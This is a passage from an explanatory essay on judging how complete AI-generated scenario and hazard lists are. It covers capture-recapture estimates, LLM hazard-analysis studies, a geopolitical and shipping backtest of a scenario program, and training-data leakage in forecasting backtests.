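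Some studies report "agreement" with a reference list, which can mean precision or recall. *Simulating Sponsor-HTA Conversations* (2025) describes an AI system that drafts questions NICE might ask a company. The paper reports 80 to 85 per cent agreement with NICE's real questions. This figure is apparently precision, because the paper describes the other 15 to 20 per cent as relevant questions that NICE had not asked in that form. *Multi-agent generative AI to simulate sponsor-HTA interactions during reimbursement processes* (2026) reports the same range for a later version and adds that the system missed some of NICE's questions, probably because they concerned masked data, appendices or requests for specific figures.

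If NICE asked a company 40 questions and the system predicted 20, of which 17 were right, its precision would be 85 per cent, but the system would have missed 23 of the questions the company needed to prepare for.

### Estimating what both lists missed

The system and the reviewers together found 18 valid issues with the lorlatinib submission. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many both missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

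For two lists of omissions, let n₁ and n₂ be the number of valid items on each, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the first list that the second finder also found is m/n₁. If the second finder was as likely to find an item on the first list as any other item, this share should be close to n₂/N, the share of all items that the second finder found. Setting the two equal gives:

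N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, an AI system lists 20 valid scenarios and the reviewers list 15, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing from both. Multiplying the 10 scenarios found only by the system by the five found only by the reviewers, then dividing by the 10 found by both, gives the same estimate.

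For lorlatinib, the estimated total is 16 × 14 / 12, or 18.7, which suggests that the two lists together missed less than one issue. The result depends on how strictly the researchers matched the issues. If two of the 12 matches were pairs of different issues, the lists would contain 20 issues instead of 18, and the estimate would be 22.4.

The method's estimate also depends on recall, a figure missing from the larger study. If the system found 90 per cent of the reviewers' analyses, its eight new scenarios would imply that about one more was absent from both lists. If it found 60 per cent, they would imply about five.

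These estimates all assume that the finders share no blind spots. In the next example, also invented, 50 scenarios are missing from a company's submission. Half concern assumptions that appear in its text, and each finder spots 80 per cent of those. The other half require clinical experience to think of, and each finder spots 20 per cent of them.

| Missing scenarios | Total | Found by the AI system | Found by the reviewers | Found by both |
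|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Need clinical experience | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 25 | 25 | 17 |

The formula gives 25 × 25 / 17, or about 37. Since the lists contain 33 different scenarios, a planner would conclude that about four were missing from both, but 17 were. The estimate is too low because the finders overlap heavily on the obvious scenarios, which makes both look more thorough than they are. Adding ten scenarios that neither finder could think of would not change the estimate.

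Applying the formula to each row separately gives 25 for each, which is correct, because within each row the finders' chances are the same for every scenario. But the second row has too few scenarios for a reliable estimate. If the finders had happened to share two of them, the estimate would have been 12.5, and if they had shared none, there would have been no estimate. Still, a planner who finds almost no overlap among scenarios of one type can infer that both lists probably miss many scenarios of that type.

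The NICE studies are likely to have this problem because the system and the reviewers both work from the company's submission, and the language model has probably learned from earlier reviews. Pairing two language models would be worse, since their answers tend to be similar.

The estimate can also be too high if one finder sees the other's list and deliberately looks for something else. The reviewers add only what the company left out, so the company's scenarios and the reviewers' additions cannot serve as the two lists. Reading another list can also narrow a person's thinking, and *The Competence Shadow* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI draft anchors the safety engineer who reviews it. Both finders should therefore finish their lists before either sees the other's.

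A planner can test for shared blind spots by getting a third list from people who rely on different knowledge. For a cancer drug, these could be nurses and doctors who know the disease but have not read the submission. If the first two lists imply that one scenario is missing but the nurses and doctors find six new valid ones, the first two finders shared blind spots.

### Hazard lists in industry

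Safety engineers also compare lists made by language models with lists made by experts, and some of their studies report recall. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, worked on a hazard analysis method that begins by listing a system's sensors, controllers and actuators (the parts that carry out commands). An engineer then asks how each part could act unsafely, so leaving a part off the list means missing all its hazards.

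Chen and Fleming gave language models 100 patents and asked them to list every such part. One query found 65.6 per cent of the parts on their reference list. Combining the answers to four differently worded queries raised this figure to 92.1 per cent, although the gains shrank after the second query.

These figures give a rough measure of how often the queries miss the same parts. If each query had missed parts independently of the others, four queries together would have missed 0.344⁴, or 1.4 per cent. They missed 7.9 per cent, more than five times as many, so some parts must be hard for every query to find. Chen and Fleming attribute the limit to the ambiguity of natural language. The task was easier than finding a missing scenario, because the patent mentions every part on the list.

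The highest published figures come from tasks like this one, where the answers are in documents the system can search. Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, report a hazard recall of 92 per cent for GPT-4.1 on work in which people and robots take products apart. The model could look up safety standards that the researchers had organised as a network of linked facts. The lorlatinib result of 86 per cent is similar, and that system also worked from a long submission. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested its own tool on a small manufacturing case. The tool produced better hazard lists than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time, but its lists were less complete than those the experts wrote alone.

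A list can closely resemble the experts' list even when most of its entries are invalid. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of an industrial plant's pipes and instruments. Each model filled in a worksheet of what could go wrong, which the researchers compared with one by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so even at 37 per cent fewer than 13 would have been valid. The valid share is a kind of precision, and doesn't measure how many of the experts' scenarios the models missed.

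A model can also list a hazard and then dismiss it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 car-industry cases in which a vehicle accelerates or pulls without the driver intending it, and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine recent models. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for describing how the danger would develop was 0.20 out of 1. Their main failure was leaving out details of the situation that affected the risk.

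The models then rated each hazard, with the lowest rating meaning that the hazard needs no special safety measures. They gave this rating to 14.9 per cent of the hazards that experts had rated higher. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 per cent. A planner who asks a model to list scenarios and then remove the unimportant ones could lose a consequential possibility, and should keep the full list.

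Expert lists have gaps too. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, earlier teams had listed 68 and then 290 ways in which software for planning radiotherapy could fail. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had staff use four language models to look for more. The models generated 190, of which the staff removed 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new ones.

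The staff scored the 79 risks without looking at the models' scores, and only three exceeded the high-risk threshold. All three involved people assuming that someone else, or the software, had done a check. The most serious was a hospital skipping its own quality checks because it thought the program had already done them. On average, the models rated the risks three times as high as the staff did, so the models' scores would have been a poor guide to which risks mattered.

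The study cannot show how many failures remain unlisted, because the staff removed every failure that the earlier teams had already found and did not report how many they removed. Capture-recapture uses that number to estimate how many failures both lists missed. Given the models' 79 additions, the estimate would be about 13 if they had rediscovered 250 of the earlier 290 failures, but about 490 if they had rediscovered only 40.

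## A planning program's scenarios compared with five years of events

Abdelwahed and colleagues checked their planning program, Polyscene, by giving it the state of the world on 1 January 2021 and comparing its scenarios with events up to 1 January 2026. Unlike a list written by experts, a record of events can include possibilities that all the experts overlooked.

Cross-impact balance analysis finds combinations of driver states that fit together, while Polyscene searches an analyst's list of possible events for chains that lead to such combinations. In this backtest, a script filled in the starting state from data, and a chain could have at most five events. Polyscene returns one scenario for each outcome it can reach, where an outcome is the state of all the drivers at the end of a chain.

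### How the search proves a set complete

In the simplified version of Shell's exercise, the drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region is at war. In 1972 the cartel is united and the region is at peace. Five events can follow:

- War breaks out.
- The United States resupplies its ally, which requires a war.
- The cartel imposes an embargo, which requires the resupply and a united cartel.
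- The cartel splits.
- The American economy grows, which requires a split.

With a limit of three events, these conditions allow 14 chains, including the one in which nothing happens. The program then applies rules for what makes a scenario usable. Each actor needs a reason for what it does. The chain must change the importing country's ability to buy oil, which is Shell's concern, and must not end with a united cartel at peace, which Shell already expected. An event that nobody chooses, such as a war or a split, must lead to an action by one of the actors. In this model, only the resupply responds to a war, and only growth responds to a split.

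| Chains of up to three events | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A war with no resupply after it, or a split with no growth after it | 10 | Rejected, because the event leads to nothing |
| No events | 1 | Rejected, because nothing changes |
| War, resupply | 1 | Rejected, because the ability to buy oil is the same |
| War, resupply, embargo | 1 | Kept: united cartel, region at war |
| Split, growth | 1 | Kept: divided cartel, region at peace |

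A solver, software that looks for any arrangement satisfying a set of logical conditions, does the searching. The first search returns the war, resupply and embargo. The analyst then forbids every chain that ends with a united cartel and a war, and the next search returns the split and growth. After the analyst forbids that outcome too, a third search finds nothing. Polyscene does all of this in one run, with the same result. The solver covers every chain, often by ruling out whole groups at once, so an empty search proves that no further scenario exists. Researchers call this bounded exhaustive search. When the search for aircraft collisions found nothing, that did not prove that none were possible.

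The proof holds only for these events, this starting state, these rules and this limit on the number of events. The drivers allow one more outcome, a divided cartel in a region at war. Eight of the 14 chains reach it, and five of those leave the ability to buy oil unchanged. The program rejects the other three, such as a split followed by growth and then war, only because the war leads to no later action, and that requirement is about good storytelling, not oil. With a limit of four events, the program accepts a longer chain to the same outcome, and the set grows to three scenarios.

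Leaving out a fact can do more damage. If the analyst had forgotten to record that the cartel wants an embargo, the program would reject the embargo as unmotivated, and the disruption scenario would drop out. The program would then search for further scenarios, find none, and prove the remaining set complete just as rigorously.

### Six countries from 2021 to 2026

In the first backtest, an analyst for an organisation that trades with China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States asks which wars between these countries are possible. The six countries make 15 pairs. Each pair is a driver that ends either at war or not at war, so there are 32,768 possible outcomes.

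The model has 65 types of event, taken from a standard classification of interactions between states reported in the news. Each pair of countries starts as neutral, tense, hostile or at war. A threat makes a tense pair hostile, and a hostile pair goes to war when one side masses its forces and strikes. A script set each pair's starting state using the final week of 2020 in GDELT, a database of events coded from world news. Abdelwahed and colleagues set the script's thresholds using 2020 news about eight pairs of countries whose relations were clear. The script misclassified one of these pairs, India and China, as neutral because talks dominated the news in that final week.

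On the start date, no two of the countries were at war. Iran was hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States. Relations were tense between Russia and each of those three countries, and between China and the United States. Within five events, the program reached eight outcomes, five with one war and three with two. Each war was one of five: Iran against Israel, Ukraine or the United States, or Russia against Ukraine or the United States.

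Three of the 15 pairs went to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and the United States and Iran struck each other in June 2025. All three were among the program's five pairs. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three about 2 per cent of the time, because only ten of the 455 ways to choose three pairs from 15 fall entirely within a given five.

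Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because the starting data already showed which countries were on bad terms. A simple rule that uses the same data is a fairer comparison.

| Pairs listed | Number | Wars included | Share of listed pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 3 of 3 | 20% |
| Hostile or tense at the start | 7 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| Polyscene, up to five events | 5 | 3 of 3 | 60% |
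| Hostile at the start | 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The rule that lists every hostile or tense pair also has a recall of 100 per cent. The only effect of adding the 65 event types was to remove two of the seven pairs, Russia with Israel and China with the United States. Removing two pairs at random would have kept all three wars 29 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the event model contains more information than the starting data.

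Conflict forecasters routinely use simple baselines. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest to predict deaths in armed conflicts. The organisers supplied benchmarks that forecast no deaths anywhere or repeat the last observed figure, and later added one that uses a country's figures from the past 12 months as its range of forecasts.

The equivalent here would be a list of pairs that had recently fought. Abdelwahed and colleagues count two countries as at war when each strikes the other's forces or territory. By that definition, Russia and Ukraine had fought from 2014, Iran and Israel in Syria in 2018, and Iran and the United States in January 2020. These are the three pairs that fought again after 2021. The list would also include Russia and the United States if Russian mercenaries in Syria count. Anyone who proposes this rule now already knows the outcomes, so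 a good score would not be strong evidence for it either. The rule would also miss every war between countries that had not fought before, which is where planners need the most help.

Leaving a war between China and the United States off the list counts in the program's favour in the backtest only because the two countries did not fight. China trades with all five of the other countries, so that war may be the most consequential possibility for an organisation worried about trade.

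The program does worse when tested on whole outcomes instead of each pair separately. Three combinations of wars occurred: Russia and Ukraine alone, that war together with one between Iran and Israel, and, for a few days in June 2025, both of those together with one between Iran and the United States. The five-event set contains only the first combination. It has a scenario in which Iran fights both Israel and the United States, but Russia and Ukraine are at peace in it. A shipping company that planned to move business from the Black Sea to the Gulf if war came would need a scenario in which the wars overlap.

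Allowing longer chains of events helps somewhat. The program produced 5 outcomes with a limit of four events, 8 with five, 9 with six and 11 with seven. Raising the limit never removes an outcome, because any chain that fits a smaller limit also fits a larger one. The seven-event set includes simultaneous wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States, but still no outcome with three wars.

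### Four shipping routes

The second backtest covers disruptions to shipping in the Suez and Panama canals, in the Strait of Hormuz and at Baltimore's port. Its question is how a disruption would affect a company's stock of parts or, for Hormuz, a refinery's stock of crude oil. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether shipping lines have diverted their ships, and whether the company has stopped a production line.

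The program returned three outcomes for Suez: the canal closed, ships diverted, or both. The second outcome occurred in December 2023, when container lines began avoiding the Red Sea after attacks on ships. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. No scenario included a factory stoppage, the possibility that mattered most to a manufacturer deciding how much stock to hold.

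In the model, a stop can happen only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and these six events already exceed the limit of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues say a higher limit could reach a stop but would take more computing time, though the Suez search took 0.07 seconds on a laptop. They chose five because it is the smallest limit at which the conflict model can produce two wars at once, and then used the same limit for car parts.

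Allowing seven events produced the same three Suez outcomes as allowing four, so the set looked complete, but it still lacked the outcome that stopped the factories. The limit applies to the number of events, and a late delivery counts as one event whether it lasts a day or a month. A model with a single event called "a month's delay" might therefore have produced the factory stoppage within the limit.

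The three outcomes are also less of an achievement than they seem, because together with normal conditions they are the four combinations of open or closed and diverted or not, which a plain two-driver grid would also contain. The sets for the other routes have the same three outcomes, so they were certain to include any closure or diversion that occurred, as long as no production line stopped.

In March 2024 a ship hit a bridge at Baltimore, the port closed and shipping lines diverted. The scenario set includes this sequence. In Panama, a drought that began in mid-2023 reduced canal traffic, and in January 2024 the shipping company Maersk began moving one service's cargo across the country by rail. The Panama set includes a diversion, but in that scenario an accident blocks the canal and ships go around South America. The model has no railway, so the program could not have produced Maersk's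 route whatever the limit on events. As in scenario discovery, only possibilities within the model's boundary can appear. The set would not have helped a company decide whether to book rail capacity.

None of the three Hormuz outcomes had occurred by 1 January 2026, but the Iran war began after that date. Rahman (2026) reported in June, in *Ship crossings halve as Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over Israeli attacks*, that Iran had declared the strait closed. Hilotin reported in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* that tanker traffic was down by 90 per cent. Polyscene's script treats a route as closed when traffic falls below 35 per cent of normal and the news reports many incidents there. If the backtest had ended nine months later, at least one of the Hormuz scenarios would probably have counted as a success.

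### What the designers already knew

Polyscene had no information from after 1 January 2021, but its developers did. As precautions, Abdelwahed and colleagues drew the shipping events from literature published before 2021 and did not count the March 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, because they had used it to set a threshold. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

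The choice of subjects is harder to correct because it seems to reflect knowledge of what happened later. Few planners in 2020 would have put the port of Baltimore on a list of four shipping routes to worry about. Most groups of six countries had no wars among them in the next five years, and this group had three. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same problem with questions that researchers write after the fact, since the choice of question can reveal something about the answer. A cleaner backtest would choose its subjects by a rule that someone could have applied in 2020, such as the four routes that carried the most cargo that year.

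### Why language models are harder to backtest

A language model asked today for scenarios as of January 2021 has been trained on text about the invasion of Ukraine, the idle car plants and the bridge collapse in Baltimore. If its scenarios include these events, there is no way to tell whether it would have included them without that knowledge. Having the model write Polyscene's list of events would not solve this, because the list would reflect its knowledge of the outcomes.

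Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is only a partial remedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The models did better on questions whose answers were in their training data, and the instruction closed only 48 per cent of that gap. It closed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

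The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions about events too recent to be in either model's training data, the two scored about the same.

Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations free of later facts 98.8 per cent of the time, yet their gap was larger than that of other models. This limits methods like the one in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which splits a model's explanation into claims and dates each one. These methods can catch a leak that appears in the explanation, but not one that only shifts the forecast.

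Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out how much a small leak matters. Suppose that leaked knowledge pulls a forecast part of the way from the honest probability towards what happened, and call that share w. If the honest forecast's Brier score is b, the remaining error is (1 − w) times the original and its square is (1 − w)² × b. The undeserved improvement is therefore:

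b − (1 − w)² × b = b × w × (2 − w)

For example, without leakage a model might have given an invasion a 10 per cent chance, for a score of 0.81 when it happened. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast becomes 55 per cent and the score falls to about 0.20, three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. Had the forecast without leakage been 90 per cent, the score would have been 0.01, and even a complete leak could hardly have improved it. Leakage therefore inflates results most for surprising events, which are the ones that a test for missing scenarios is about. The formula assumes that leaked information moves the forecast towards the truth, but a half-remembered rumour might not.

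Zhang and Stadie also found that the usual check for leakage, comparing scores before and after the end of the training data, is unreliable. Four of five leading models failed it even though every question resolved after their training data ended. Training legitimately gives models more information about the months just before that date, so their forecasts get worse the later a question resolves, even when nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie propose using an outside reference, such as a second model that cannot have been trained on the answers but loses accuracy over time in a similar way.

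Planners could adapt that to scenario sets by giving the same request to two models from one family, one trained before an event and one after. If only the newer model includes the event in its set, leakage is a likely reason, but so is its better general ability. The planners should also compare the two models on events that neither could have read about.

Researchers have tried to keep models from using what they know about the events. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces every name and shifts every date so that the model cannot tell which real events the text describes. This may work for an obscure dispute, but a large country massing troops on the border of a smaller one that it used to rule would be recognisable even with the names changed. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch only on text available before its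 year. The 2021 model would share Polyscene's start date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on nothing written after that year. At 1.3 and 7.24 billion parameters, these models are tiny by current standards, so a weak scenario set from one of them would be little evidence of what planners' current tools can do.

Web search can also leak information from after the cutoff date into a test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found that such leaks were pervasive, for instance through old pages that had since been updated. It recommends using fixed copies of the web from the date in question. The effect of leakage can be large. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that its designers keep updating with new events, reports that testing on outdated data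 made market forecasts look 147 per cent better.

### Scoring sets written before the events

The clean alternative is to write the scenarios first and wait to see what happens. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that developers who test forecasts this way wait days or weeks for each result. Planners would have to wait years, because scenarios usually look at least five years ahead, and most AI models are out of use long before then. The best available compromise is to test a model on the months since its training data ended, which shows how well it anticipates near events but not how well it anticipates distant ones.

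Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*. GPT-4o-mini read the background to a developing story and listed ten things that might happen next, and it did this 16 times. The test events took place after January 2024, beyond the end of the model's training data. In 7.6 per cent of cases, a single list of ten included something that happened. With all 160 suggestions combined, the figure was 25.4 per cent.

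If the 16 lists had been independent and every case equally hard, the combined figure would have been about 72 per cent. The shortfall suggests that the lists largely repeated each other, or that the model would have missed some events however many lists it generated.

Chang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with rewards for suggestions that were both valid and varied. Another language model judged that the trained model's 160 suggestions included a real event in 30.3 per cent of cases, up from 25.9 per cent before training. Measured by the similarity of embeddings, the rate rose from 20.6 to 41.9 per cent, but the training had rewarded that same similarity, so the smaller gain is more believable. The models are small or old, and current ones would probably do better, but the design suits any model. It measures how often a set contains what happened and how much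 each further list adds.

Some researchers save a model's answers while a crisis is still unfolding. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) recorded how current models analysed the Middle East war in March 2026, a war that began after their training data ended. Later readers can compare these answers with what followed, knowing that the models had not already seen the outcome.

People have also graded *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes how AI might develop through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A separate tally, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company that followed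 the scenario, found it hard to measure how many details a story gets right.

Both scorecards start from the predictions in the story, so they miss any important event the story never mentions. To score omissions, someone has to first list the period's important events and then check how many of them the scenarios contain.

*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) deals with scenario projections that depend on assumptions such as how well a vaccine works. It recommends drivers that people can measure afterwards, ideally on a continuous scale. For example, "fewer than 200,000 passengers a year" would be much easier to check in ten years' time than "the ferries lose support".

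The island council could set up such a test for its ferry plan in an afternoon. It would file the chatbot's four scenarios, with the date and the model's name, alongside a baseline, such as a list of everything that had interrupted the ferry service in the past 20 years. It would also ask someone who had not seen the scenarios, perhaps the editor of the local newspaper, to keep a list of events that affected the ferries. If the editor later lists a late harbour cable, the council can check whether the scenarios and the baseline both missed it. If only the scenarios did, the council could have found the gap before ordering the ferries by checking them against its own records.
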